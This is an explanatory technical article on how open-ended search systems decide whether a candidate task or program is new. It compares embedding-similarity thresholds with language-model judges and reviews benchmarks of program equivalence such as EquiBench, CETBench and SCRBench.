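# When novelty judges mistake surface changes for new tasks, programs and ideas

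## How a search archive decides that something is new

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new and varied things instead of working towards one fixed goal. These things may be training tasks for a robot, computer programs, stories or research ideas. A generator, now usually a large language model, proposes a candidate. If the candidate differs enough from what the search has already found, the system stores it in an archive, which the generator draws on for its next proposals. Many current systems use a language model, or a numerical measure of how similar two texts are, to decide whether a candidate differs enough. Either method can mistake a renamed old task for a new one, and the search then wastes effort on repeats.

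*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes the general loop. At each step, a model is given part of the archive, since showing all of a large archive would cost too much, and writes one new candidate. The candidate joins the archive if it passes a novelty test. The paper's own system uses this loop to map what a language model can and cannot do, with one model inventing tasks and another attempting them.

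Later candidates grow out of earlier ones in the archive, so a wrong decision about what to store affects the proposals that come after it. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes tasks for a simulated robot, each as a description plus the program code for its environment. For every proposal, the system picks a random archive entry, finds the tasks most like it, and shows the generator five that the robot learned and five that it failed. In one run, the robot could already cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The generator then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it, starting from the skill it had learned on the moving segments. Such entries are usually called stepping stones.

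### Novelty as distance between behaviours

Before language models, the test for novelty was a distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed a search that ignores its goal and rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike its predecessors. The experimenter describes behaviour with a few numbers, such as the spot where a walking robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is then its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, which *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) writes in essentially this form:

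ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k closest behaviours in the archive and the current population, and dist compares behaviours only. Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops 2, 3 and 7 metres from the three nearest recorded stopping points. Its score is the mean of those distances, 4. In Lehman and Stanley's version, a candidate that scores above a fixed minimum enters the archive permanently. In mazes whose dead ends lie close to the exit, this search needed significantly fewer trials to produce robots that got out than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

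Changing only a candidate's appearance does not raise this score. If every neuron in the robot's controller is relabelled, the robot still stops at the same spot, so the distance between copy and original is zero. Lehman and Stanley rely on many programs producing the same behaviour, because this keeps the number of behaviours small enough to explore. It can also hide differences, since a score based only on final position treats a robot that walks to a spot and one that crawls there as the same.

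Researchers gave up hand-made measures of novelty mostly because someone has to choose the numbers. This requires prior knowledge of the system and the task, as *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out, and the designer has to choose again for each new problem. A robot's final position may be enough to describe its behavior, but a short story has no obvious coordinates. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) identifies reliance on such low-level measures as the obstacle to using these methods for creative writing, and uses a language model to assess both quality and diversity. A search can also exploit hand-made formulas by producing many superficially different but trivial solutions. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a language model to judge what people find interesting in *OMNI* (2023).

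Measuring behaviour is also slow, because the candidate has to run first. In OMNI-EPIC, training the robot on a single task takes about an hour on two graphics processors, so it helps to discard repeats before training. But a judge that works before the run has only the candidate's text and code, so the archive loses the protection against relabelling that measured behaviour provides.

### The gate, step by step

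The novelty gate is the step at which a system admits or rejects a candidate, and the novelty judge is whatever makes that decision.

The system first computes an embedding of the candidate: a list of numbers by which a trained model represents a text or program, so that similar items lie close together. OMNI-EPIC embeds a task's description and its code together. Next the system compares this embedding with those of the archive entries, commonly by cosine similarity:

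cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The k entries with the highest similarity become the reference pool, the earlier work that the judge uses for comparison. Faldor and colleagues retrieve ten tasks. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) retrieve three in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, which describes a system that evolves language models and test tasks together.

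The system then puts the candidate and its neighbours into a prompt and asks a language model for a verdict. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which applies the scheme to recommendations, the model returns brief reasoning and a variable called is_novel, set to 0 or 1. A candidate judged novel enters the archive at once. Systems usually discard the others, but QD-Rec gives them a second chance through a blind comparison of quality with their nearest neighbour.

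Some systems stop after the embedding step and admit anything that lies far enough from its neighbours. Others also consult a language model, but they differ in what they ask it. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) uses a prompt adapted from ShinkaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, to have the model judge whether two pieces of code are "meaningfully different". OMNI-EPIC has the model judge whether a new task is interesting, and a single ground, such as novelty or being fun to watch, is enough. A repeated task could therefore be admitted without being judged new.

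A repeat can get through in two ways. The prompt may include the original, but the language model may fail to recognise the match. Or the original may never reach the prompt. If the system retrieves the ten most similar items and the original ranks eleventh, the model can't compare the two.

### Same on the surface, same in function

A surface variant is a candidate that differs from an earlier one in names, wording, layout or trivial parameters, but not in what it does or claims. A functional difference is a difference in outputs, steps taken, skills required or claims made, whichever matters for the purpose.

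Surface variants can make up most of a collection. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) describes how LEMUR, a collection of neural-network code, was cleaned by grouping near-identical texts and keeping one from each group. This left 1,065 of 109,913 records. Many of the others were the same network with different comments, variable names or hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). A changed learning rate is trivial in a study of network designs, but in a search for good training settings, the same clean-up would have removed the differences being studied.

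The definition needs its last clause, about the purpose at hand, because two programs can be the same for one purpose and different for another. Insertion sort takes each number in a list in turn and slides it back to its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the two. Both produce the same output for every list of numbers, but on a thousand numbers in random order, insertion sort makes roughly 250,000 comparisons and merge sort about 9,000. Someone who just wants a short guest list in order can treat them as the same program, while someone who collects algorithms would count them as two. Renaming all the variables in merge sort would give neither person anything new.

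*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied language models' answers are, counts two outputs as different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Its example is a story retold with an identical plot and new character names, which counts as the same story. The criterion also works for archives once the user is specified, such as a reader, a programmer or a robot in training. Unlike a plain distance, it can give different results depending on which item the user sees first. Someone who has read a short proof may gain from a longer one that contains it, but someone who has read the longer one gains nothing from the short one, so the order in which candidates arrive can matter.

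The criterion is hard to apply automatically. Zhang and colleagues found that standard measures of word overlap and embedding similarity diverged from human judgement. They then labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. That is a small test, but the classifier agreed with the human labels only 79% of the time, even though it was trained for exactly this question on labels from the same people.

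### Three candidates at the gate

Suppose an archive of tasks for a game-playing agent is meant to build up a wide range of skills, and its only task so far is "collect wood". The three candidates to add are "gather wood", "collect 5 wood" and "make a stone pickaxe". These tasks come from the OMNI experiments, which used a simpler, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

The system first checks "gather wood". Its embedding should be close to that of "collect wood", since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the system retrieves "collect wood" as the neighbour and gives both to the language model. If the game rewards the agent for the same event in either case, "gather wood" is a surface variant and the model should answer "not new". If it answers "new", perhaps because "gather" suggests picking up fallen branches and "collect" suggests felling trees, it has made a false-novel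 verdict, which is a judgment that a surface variant is new.

"Collect 5 wood" is slightly less clear-cut. The agent has to repeat an act it already knows, and the number is a trivial parameter for an archive of skills, so calling the task new would again be a false-novel verdict. An archive meant to train patience over long tasks might well include it, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that even "gather wood" gives an agent with no knowledge of English something new to learn, because it doesn't yet know that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing.

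"Make a stone pickaxe" requires the agent to obtain stone as well as wood and then craft a tool. Retrieval still returns "collect wood" as the nearest neighbour because it is the only entry in the archive. The correct verdict is "new". A model that rejects the task, for example because it also involves wood, gives a false-duplicate verdict, which means it judges a functionally different candidate to be a repeat. The risk grows once the archive also holds "make a wood pickaxe", which differs from the candidate by one word.

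A false-novel verdict puts a repeat in the archive. The system may spend an hour of training on it, and the generator may later receive it as an example to build on, but someone can still find the repeat and remove it. A false-duplicate verdict discards the candidate and whatever the search might have built on it, and nobody will know unless the system logs its rejections. Either error is easy to eliminate by making the other worse. For example, a judge that admits everything never gives a false-duplicate verdict, but it also admits every repeat.

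How many repeats end up in an archive depends on the generator as much as on the judge. If 80 of 100 candidates are surface variants and the judge errs on one in ten of each kind, it admits 8 variants and 18 of the 20 new candidates, so nearly a third of its 26 admissions are repeats. A flawless judge would also admit 26 if the generator had produced 26 new candidates. Lu and colleagues report that 1,330 tasks passed their novelty filter in 5,000 generations, or about 27%, but that rate alone doesn't show how many of the admitted tasks were repeats.

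## Embedding distance and similarity thresholds

A gate that relies on embeddings alone rejects a candidate if its similarity to the nearest archive entry exceeds a preset threshold. This takes little compute because the system calls an embedding model once per candidate and the rest is arithmetic. Other systems use the threshold only to decide which candidates a language model should examine. In both designs, some candidates enter the archive based only on their similarity score.

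### What a threshold of 0.95 means

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a cosine similarity compares with a threshold. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), each of length 5:

cos(a, b) = (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96

That is just above a threshold of 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the embedding model and the material, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that two programs are 95% the same. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* measured the diversity of a run as 1 minus the average similarity between its candidates. Without a novelty gate, diversity was 0.02 for programs that schedule jobs on rented computers and 0.26 for programs that pack circles into a square, which means the average similarity was 0.98 on the first task and 0.74 on the second. A threshold of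 0.95 would treat an average pair of scheduling programs as near-copies, but on circle packing it would flag only unusually similar pairs.

### ShinkaEvolve's two-stage gate

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) combine a threshold with a language model in *ShinkaEvolve*. The system divides its programs into separate subpopulations, called islands, so that they don't all converge on the same solution. Each new program then goes through these steps:

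1. A language model changes the editable part of an existing program. In the circle-packing runs, 45% of proposals were small edits, 45% were full rewrites and 10% combined two programs.
2. The system embeds only the editable code. The fixed code is the same in every program and would make them all look more alike.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and those of the other programs on the island.
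4. If the highest similarity is at or below the threshold, for example 0.95, the program goes on to be run and scored. If it is above, the system asks a language model whether the program is meaningfully different, and rejects it if the answer is no.

A surface variant that scores below the threshold therefore never reaches the language model. The model can only reverse rejections that a gate rejecting everything above 0.95 would have made, so it can prevent false-duplicate verdicts but not false-novel ones. It may even add false-novel verdicts if it mistakes a near-copy for something new. In OMNI-EPIC, by contrast, the language model examines every proposed task.

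Under this arrangement, the language model also checks mostly small edits, since these leave most of the text unchanged. A thorough rewrite of an old algorithm is more likely to fall below the similarity threshold and skip the check. A copy of a program on another island can also skip it, because the comparison covers only one island.

The threshold and the second stage are both optional settings. In the 2026 package of Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*, the default threshold is 0.99 and no language model is set for judging novelty. Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use embeddings alone in *CUCo*, a system that writes programs for groups of graphics processors. If a candidate is too similar to an entry in the database, the system's gate rejects it and the system generates another. They say this helps stop the search from repeatedly proposing minor variants of its best program, but they don't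 test the gate separately in their experiments.

### Does the gate improve the search?

Lange and colleagues did test their threshold, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They compared a search that accepted every proposal, one that rejected proposals with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and one that also used the language model. Rejecting proposals by embedding similarity improved results substantially, and adding the language model helped only a little more. Lange and colleagues concluded that embedding similarity is already an effective proxy for novelty.

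The experiment gave the language model only programs with similarity above 0.95, so the model's small contribution is not evidence about repeats below that threshold. The experiment also measured packing quality, which a gate can improve by saving runs on near-identical programs while still admitting many rewritten copies.

A broader test found no consistent benefit from filtering. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* compared 12 versions of a search loop on five tasks, including the same circle-packing problem. It tested filters with similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, each with and without a language-model judge, and a filter that removed only exact duplicates. On circle packing, the average best score was 2.44 with no filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with the filters. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these scores are not good evidence that filtering does harm. The mildest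 filter, which removed only exact duplicates, had the lowest average, which suggests that much of the variation was noise.

On the other tasks, results with the filters were about the same or slightly worse, except on job scheduling, where a threshold of 0.8 did marginally better. The two studies used different language models and search loops, so the benefit of a filter may depend on the rest of the system.

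In the same work, light filtering sometimes helped when choosing the starting population for a search. The system generated many candidates independently and kept the best 15. Choosing by score alone usually worked well, but it sometimes filled the population with near-duplicates, and in those cases a similarity threshold of 0.98 gave better results. Stricter filtering forced the system to accept weaker programs.

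None of these experiments tests whether the individual verdicts were right. That requires pairs of programs whose similarities and differences are already known.

### Pairs of programs with known differences

Zhang and Lu (2026) assembled 30 such pairs in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*. They classify each pair by whether the two texts are similar, whether the results are the same, and whether the programs take the same steps to reach them, which gives eight combinations. They left out the two in which everything matches or nothing does. They also left out two that they consider impossible, in which the programs take the same steps but reach different results, leaving four groups.

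Zhang and Lu scored every pair with existing similarity measures. BLEU counts the short sequences of words and symbols that two texts share, and syntax-tree similarity compares the grammatical structure of the code. They also used two embedding models, Jina and Qwen3, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. CodeBERTScore also uses embeddings, but matches them symbol by symbol. The table shows their average scores.

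| Pair | Example | Number of pairs | BLEU | Syntax tree | CodeBERTScore | Jina | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, same results, different steps | Matrix multiplication with the loops in another order | 3 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Similar text, different results and steps | Visiting the nearest or the farthest city next | 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
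| Different text, same results and steps | Insertion sort written with a loop or with recursion | 6 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Different text, same results, different steps | Two different sorting algorithms | 18 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The city programs show how a tiny change in text can matter. Both plan a round trip by repeatedly choosing the next city to visit, but one uses a function that finds the smallest distance and the other uses a function that finds the largest. If six towns lie one kilometre apart along a straight road and the traveller starts at one end, going to the nearest unvisited town each time gives a round trip of 10 kilometres. Going to the farthest gives 18 kilometres (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, then 3 to get home). Yet the two programs have identical syntax trees by this measure, and a code embedding gave them a similarity of 0.99.

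For an archive of algorithms, only the pairs with different text and the same steps are surface variants. The other three groups contain functional differences. If a system uses Jina's embeddings and rejects every candidate whose similarity to an archived algorithm is above a threshold, that threshold must be below 0.90 to reject an average rewritten copy. The system then also rejects candidates that look like an archived algorithm but work differently, which average 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.99 admits those candidates, but it also admits the rewritten copies. At 0.95, the system still admits the average rewritten copy and rejects the average candidate that only looks like a copy.

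Qwen3 has the same problem. Its rewritten copies have an average similarity of 0.87, below the 0.93 and 0.94 for pairs that look alike but work differently. A threshold of 0.95 would admit all of these groups as novel. Treating high similarity as a sign of novelty wouldn't help either, because programs that differ in both text and steps have the lowest scores, so the scores of the rewritten copies fall between those of two kinds of novel programs.

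Changing the purpose of the archive doesn't solve this either. Someone interested only in results would count only the similar-looking programs that produce different results as new. With Jina's embeddings, that group scores as high as any in the table.

Zhang and Lu also list individual scores for a code embedding whose averages for the first three groups match Jina's. All six similar-looking pairs with different behaviour scored higher (0.97 to 1.00) than all six rewritten copies (0.82 to 0.96). The lowest-scoring rewritten copy, a pair of merge sort versions at 0.82, also scored below 11 of the 18 pairs with different text and different steps.

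The groups' CodeBERTScore values overlap. The two matrix multiplications score 0.61, while the rewritten copies range from 0.30 to 0.87. Some thresholds would therefore sort some pairs correctly, which the averages of 0.84 and 0.60 don't show.

Zhang and Lu chose these pairs to separate text from behaviour, and most are textbook algorithms. The benchmark shows that embedding similarity can rank programs in the wrong order, but not how often this happens in a real search. If most repeats in a search are near-verbatim copies, a high threshold will remove many of them. ShinkaEvolve also uses a different embedding model, so its scores for the same pairs might differ. If the scores were similar, its language model would check the farthest-city program and could recognise it as new, but most of the rewritten copies would enter without that check.

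### Longer wording and unused code

Elaboration bias is another problem for tasks and research ideas written in prose. Creativity researchers, who sometimes score an answer by its semantic distance from a prompt or from other answers, use the term for a tendency of longer or more detailed answers to score higher without being more original.

Extra wording could get an unchanged idea past a novelty gate. As a simplified example, suppose an idea has the embedding (1, 0), and a page of background about hospitals adds (0, 0.5) without changing what the idea claims. The longer version has the embedding (1, 0.5), and its similarity to the original is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would admit it as new.

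Extra wording can also make different ideas look alike. If the generator puts every idea into the same long template, the shared text can raise their similarity scores, and the gate may reject some of them as duplicates. Modern embedding models do more than add up the contributions of words, so the size of either effect has to be measured. One test would be to lengthen existing archive entries without adding claims and count how many fall below the threshold.

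Programs can also contain code that has no effect. Zhang and Lu examined 30 programs from a search for rules that build travel routes. Two of them were far apart on CodeBLEU, a measure that combines shared wording with code structure, but both went to the nearest unvisited city. One calculated each city's future potential, but a bug set all those values to zero. The other gave distance so much weight that its remaining terms had no effect.

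### When two measures agree

Researchers sometimes defend one similarity measure by showing that it agrees with another. Heng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *EVE*, a paper on training a model to understand images. One copy of the model writes short programs that edit pictures, for example by rotating or cropping them. A second copy answers questions about the results, such as which settings produced a given picture.

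Heng and colleagues tracked the variety of the programs by their average BLEU distance and by the average cosine distance between their embeddings. Both distances increased during training, and Heng and colleagues took this as confirmation that BLEU is a reliable stand-in for differences in what the code means.

But both measures use the text of the programs, so a change in wording can raise both even when the programs do the same thing. In Zhang and Lu's benchmark, for example, BLEU and Jina both give rewritten copies lower similarity scores than programs that look alike but behave differently, so they agree with each other and are both wrong as measures of behaviour.

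There are two further reasons for caution about the result in EVE. Training rewarded the program-writing model for code with little BLEU overlap, so it was partly designed to increase BLEU distance. The main runs also had only three rounds and the longest had five, and any two quantities that rise over so few rounds will appear to move together.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* has a similar overlap, because its gate and diversity measure used the same embeddings. The filters raised average diversity on four of the five tasks, but rejecting candidates with similar embeddings tends to spread the remaining embeddings out, whether or not the programs behave differently.

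Heng and colleagues also made a better check by embedding the edited pictures. The average distance between the pictures rose along with the distances between programs. Renaming a variable doesn't alter the picture a program produces, so this is evidence that the output changed. It doesn't prove that the programs made new kinds of edits, since rotating a picture by a larger angle could also increase the distance. Heng and colleagues address this with an example in which the model combined rotation with mirroring, an operation absent from the four programs it started with.

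Another check applies to each program's output during training. A program must produce several edited pictures from different settings, and the system compares these pictures directly. If two have a similarity above 0.95, the system treats them as duplicates and withholds part of the reward. This catches settings that differ in the code but make almost no visible difference.

Disagreement between measures can be useful if they draw on different information. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*, Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied functions written in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. They looked for pairs with dissimilar code but similar comments, expecting the comments to reveal a shared purpose that the code concealed. In a sample of 1,155 pairs checked by hand, the method found 97% of the equivalent pairs, but only 59% of the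 pairs it flagged were equivalent. That share rose to 84% when the two functions had the same name.

Comments describe what a programmer intended, which may differ from what the code does. Sannini and colleagues describe two functions that deduct money from an account and send it to someone else. One cancels the deduction if the payment fails, while the other ignores the failure, so the customer loses the money. Both could carry the same comment and would behave identically in every test where the payment succeeds.

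## Language-model verdicts on programs

A language model can in principle correct an embedding's mistakes, because it can work out what two programs do instead of measuring how alike they look. Its success depends partly on the wording of the prompt and partly on how much the copy differs from the original.

### Recognising a disguised program

Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026), in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, give a small example of the problem with two Python functions that add up each row of a table of numbers. One keeps a running total using a loop inside another loop, and the other applies Python's built-in sum function to every row. The two texts have almost nothing in common, but the results are the same. Software researchers call such a pair semantic clones, or Type-IV clones.

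To recognise the pair as equivalent, a judge has to disregard names and layout, infer that the inner loop computes a sum, and know that the built-in function does the same. It also has to consider unusual inputs, such as an empty row, for which both functions return zero, because two programs are functionally equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input. No general procedure can determine equivalence for all pairs of programs, and a judge that only reads the code has to predict its output.

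### ShinkaEvolve's judge prompt

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* reproduces the prompt that Lange and colleagues wrote for ShinkaEvolve's judge. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert code reviewer and shows it two pieces of code, one existing and one proposed. The model must answer NOVEL or NOT_NOVEL and then briefly explain its decision. It gets no task description, scores or output from either program.

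The prompt lists five kinds of meaningful difference:

- a different algorithm, logic or strategy
- different data structures, control flow or organisation
- new features, optimisations or capabilities
- another way of achieving the same goal that could perform differently
- different hyperparameters that could perform differently

The judge should ignore renamed variables, minor formatting, comments, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) that leaves the core logic alone.

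A judge can follow these instructions exactly and still admit trivial changes. Suppose a circle-packing program starts its search from 100 random arrangements and keeps the best result. A candidate that uses 101 has a different hyperparameter, and the extra attempt could find a better packing, so the judge should answer NOVEL. The same goes for changing the step size from 0.010 to 0.011 or using a new random seed. The condition is only that performance "could" differ, and a judge that can't run the code can rarely rule that out.

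Other changes fit both lists. Rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop alters the control flow, which counts as meaningful, but it is also refactoring that leaves the core logic unchanged. The prompt has no rule for such conflicts, so two careful judges could disagree. It also doesn't cover code that has no effect. If a candidate adds a block that never runs, a judge that doesn't notice this may mistake the block for a new feature.

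Admitting hyperparameter changes makes sense because ShinkaEvolve searches for programs with high scores, and tuning a number can raise a score. The last phase of Lange and colleagues' circle-packing run refined the best solutions, and a gate that rejected every change of settings could have blocked some of that work. But counting the admitted programs as separate algorithms is a mistake, because the prompt doesn't require them to be.

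The prompt also has room for only one existing program, which in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* is the one whose embedding is most similar to the candidate's. Suppose an archive holds two route planners: one uses a loop to visit the farthest city next, and the other uses recursion to visit the nearest. The candidate uses a loop to visit the nearest. It chooses the same route as the second program, but its text looks more like the first, so the system may show the judge only the first. The judge would then correctly find a difference, and the repeat would enter the archive.

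### EquiBench and the bias towards "inequivalent"

Benchmarks of program equivalence give some idea of how well models recognize that two programs do the same thing when they look different. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, with 400 pairs in each of six categories. Half the pairs in each category are equivalent, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

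Three categories use Python solutions from programming contests that differ in their algorithms, their variable names, or both. A fourth uses C programs from which a tool has removed some code. If the removed code could never run, the pair counts as equivalent. The last two use CUDA programs, which run on graphics processors, and short programs in x86-64 assembly, a low-level language for ordinary processors. Automatic tools restructured the code in both categories to make it faster.

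The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0% of all pairs. Renaming was the easiest category, with a best score of 91.5% and an average of 76.4%. The hardest were CUDA (best score 62.3%) and code removal (68.8%). The scores date from early 2025, so the models are now old, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

On CUDA programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. GPT-4o recognised 99% of the inequivalent pairs and none of the equivalent ones, so it labelled nearly every pair inequivalent. The bias was milder on assembly programs, where o3-mini recognised 99.5% of the inequivalent pairs and 69.5% of the equivalent ones. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look very different.

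This bias produces false-novel verdicts in a novelty gate that treats "inequivalent" as "new", because the gate admits any restructured copy that the model wrongly judges inequivalent. At o3-mini's error rate on CUDA, it would admit about 72 of every 100 restructured copies. High accuracy on the inequivalent pairs doesn't offset this, and those pairs may have been easy. Li and colleagues made them by combining code from different programs, so a model could often succeed by noticing that the two did different jobs.

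Not every model showed this bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on about 62% of each kind of CUDA pair. And o3-mini, which could reject an equivalent program that looked different, could also accept a faulty one that looked the same. Li and colleagues took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and made two broken versions, each missing an instruction at a different place. The instruction makes parallel parts of the program wait for each other, and without it one part can read data before another has finished writing them. The model called both broken versions equivalent to the original, then corrected itself after a hint about the missing instructions.

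### Several small changes at once

ShinkaEvolve's judge mostly evaluates small edits. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) tests combinations of such edits with CETBench, a benchmark that starts with pairs of contest solutions and applies one to five random changes.

The seven types of change include renaming a variable, reordering statements and swapping the two branches of a condition. Each has a harmless version and a harmful one. For example, the harmless version of a branch swap also reverses the condition, so the program behaves as before, while the harmful version reverses only the condition. Oza and colleagues ran the changed programs on the contest's tests to check that each change had its intended effect.

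Some pairs began as two copies of the same program. GPT-5.1 recognised all of them as equivalent before any changes, but only 90.5% after harmless changes, calling the other 19 of 200 inequivalent. GPT-4o, an older model, recognised 97.0% after harmless changes. GPT-5.1 noticed more of the harmful changes (93.0% against 81.0%), so part of its advantage in finding real differences came with more false alarms. The smaller GPT-5-nano beat GPT-4o on both measures, which suggests that this trade-off isn't inevitable.

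In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) found that some models can now tell almost perfectly whether small changes to a program alter its behavior. The researchers changed short introductory Python programs in one to five steps. The steps that preserved behavior were renaming a variable, adding an unused value, adding a block that never runs, reversing the order of a comparison, and turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. On 4,500 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, Qwen3-235B was right 99.69% of the time, and its accuracy hardly fell as the changes accumulated.

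That result depended on letting the model reason before it answered. With neither an instruction to do so nor a worked example, Qwen3-235B scored 98.33% after one change but 79.33% after five. With the instruction, it scored 99.33% after five. ShinkaEvolve's prompt, by contrast, asks for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so the explanation can't improve the verdict. The order matters less for models that reason privately before they reply.

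Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In EquiBench, asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 65.0% to 62.5%. In CETBench, a similar instruction helped weaker models but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on changed pairs from 85.7% to 81.1%, with equivalent and inequivalent pairs weighted equally. SCRBench's programs are short and its changes are simple, so a model can check the changes one by one. Reasoning about a longer program with an unfamiliar algorithm involves more steps that can go wrong.

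The choice of model mattered even more in SCRBench. GPT-4.1-nano recognised 99.33% of the inequivalent pairs but only 11.64% of the equivalent ones. Removing the prompt's one worked example, whose answer was "no", raised its accuracy on equivalent pairs to 31.16%. Even then, a search that used this model to save money would admit most of the disguised copies.

A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Saghatchian and colleagues gave models a list of possible changes and asked which one had altered a program's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly 94.71% of the time but named the responsible change in only 54.44% of cases. Oza and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct "no" answers and often found that the model had blamed a harmless difference between two algorithms and missed the actual fault. A novelty judge that is right about one pair may therefore be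 wrong about a similar pair without the fault.

### Solutions written independently

A generator can also repeat an old program by writing it again from scratch. Benchmarks approximate this with solutions that different people wrote for the same problem. CETBench has 1,000 such pairs that were later given only harmless edits. GPT-5.1 labelled 57.1% of them as equivalent before the edits and 54.8% afterwards, so most of its errors came from differences between the original solutions.

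Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, studied such solutions in more detail. Their dataset, PolyHuman, contains contest programs in C++, Java and Python. For each problem and language, they picked two solutions that passed all the contest's tests and one that failed. A pair counts as equivalent if both solutions passed and inequivalent if only one did. The evaluation used 7,500 pairs, covering 15 combinations of language and result for each of 500 problems. Nine models saw the problem description and both programs, and had to answer yes or no to whether the programs were equivalent.

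o4-mini performed best overall, correctly classifying 80–85% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of inequivalent ones, depending on the languages. Programs in different languages were barely harder to compare than programs in the same one. The model had scored 97% on an older benchmark of small automatic edits, so the main difficulty seems to be that the programs were written independently, rather than that their syntax was unfamiliar.

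The direction of the errors varied greatly between models, as these results for pairs of Python programs show.

| Model | Equivalent pairs recognised | Inequivalent pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50% | 71% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% |

The first four models lean towards "inequivalent", so as novelty judges they would admit too many repeats. The last two label almost everything equivalent and would reject nearly every new program. The bias that Li and colleagues found is therefore common but depends on the model, so anyone setting up a gate has to measure it for the model they use.

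On harder problems, o4-mini made both kinds of error more often. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the share of equivalent pairs it recognised fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of inequivalent pairs it wrongly called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. Sun and colleagues also found that it was more likely to call two programs equivalent when their code looked similar, even after controlling for the correct answer, difficulty, language and length. Its verdicts therefore still depend partly on surface similarity, as embeddings do.

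The verdicts weren't stable either. Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini 900 pairs three times each, and its answers were inconsistent for 162 of them (18%). It was wrong at least twice on 81 of those, which they examined by hand. When they asked it to reason step by step, it got nine of the 81 right.

Of the remaining 72, 17 were flaws in the benchmark. In four, o4-mini had found a real difference that the contest's tests had missed. In the other 13, the contest problem had several valid answers, so two correct programs could print different ones. The same weakness probably affects other benchmarks that use contest solutions, including CETBench, and some of the GPT-5.1 answers marked wrong there may be correct.

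The other 55 were genuine failures. In 21 of them, the model understood the programs' general plan but missed a detail of how they ran, such as a variable that one program updates and the other leaves alone. In another case, two programs counted pairs of numbers by moving markers along a list, one to the left and the other to the right. Because the model misunderstood the rule behind the count, it took the opposite directions as evidence that the results differed. As a novelty judge, it would have accepted an old program as new because the direction was reversed.

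Sun and colleagues also gave the 81 pairs to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models failed on 24 pairs. Both newer models corrected 19, Opus alone corrected 17, and Gemini alone corrected 12. These results don't measure either newer model's accuracy, since the pairs were chosen because o4-mini had failed on them, but they suggest that two different models could catch some of each other's errors. Stronger models have appeared since, and their error rates on independently written programs may be much lower.

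Marchezan and colleagues trained a small embedding model on pairs of semantic clones to place programs with the same behaviour close together. It detected clones better than GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model, and about as well as a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, at a much lower running cost. The comparison somewhat favours the embedding model because they used the similarity threshold that gave it the best score, whereas a search would have to fix its threshold in advance.

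### Equivalence and novelty

Even a perfect test of program equivalence would be a poor judge of novelty. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same output for every input, so the test would reject the second as a repeat, which is a false duplicate for someone collecting algorithms. If a circle-packing program prints a different arrangement when given a new random seed, the test would admit it as new even though the method hasn't changed.

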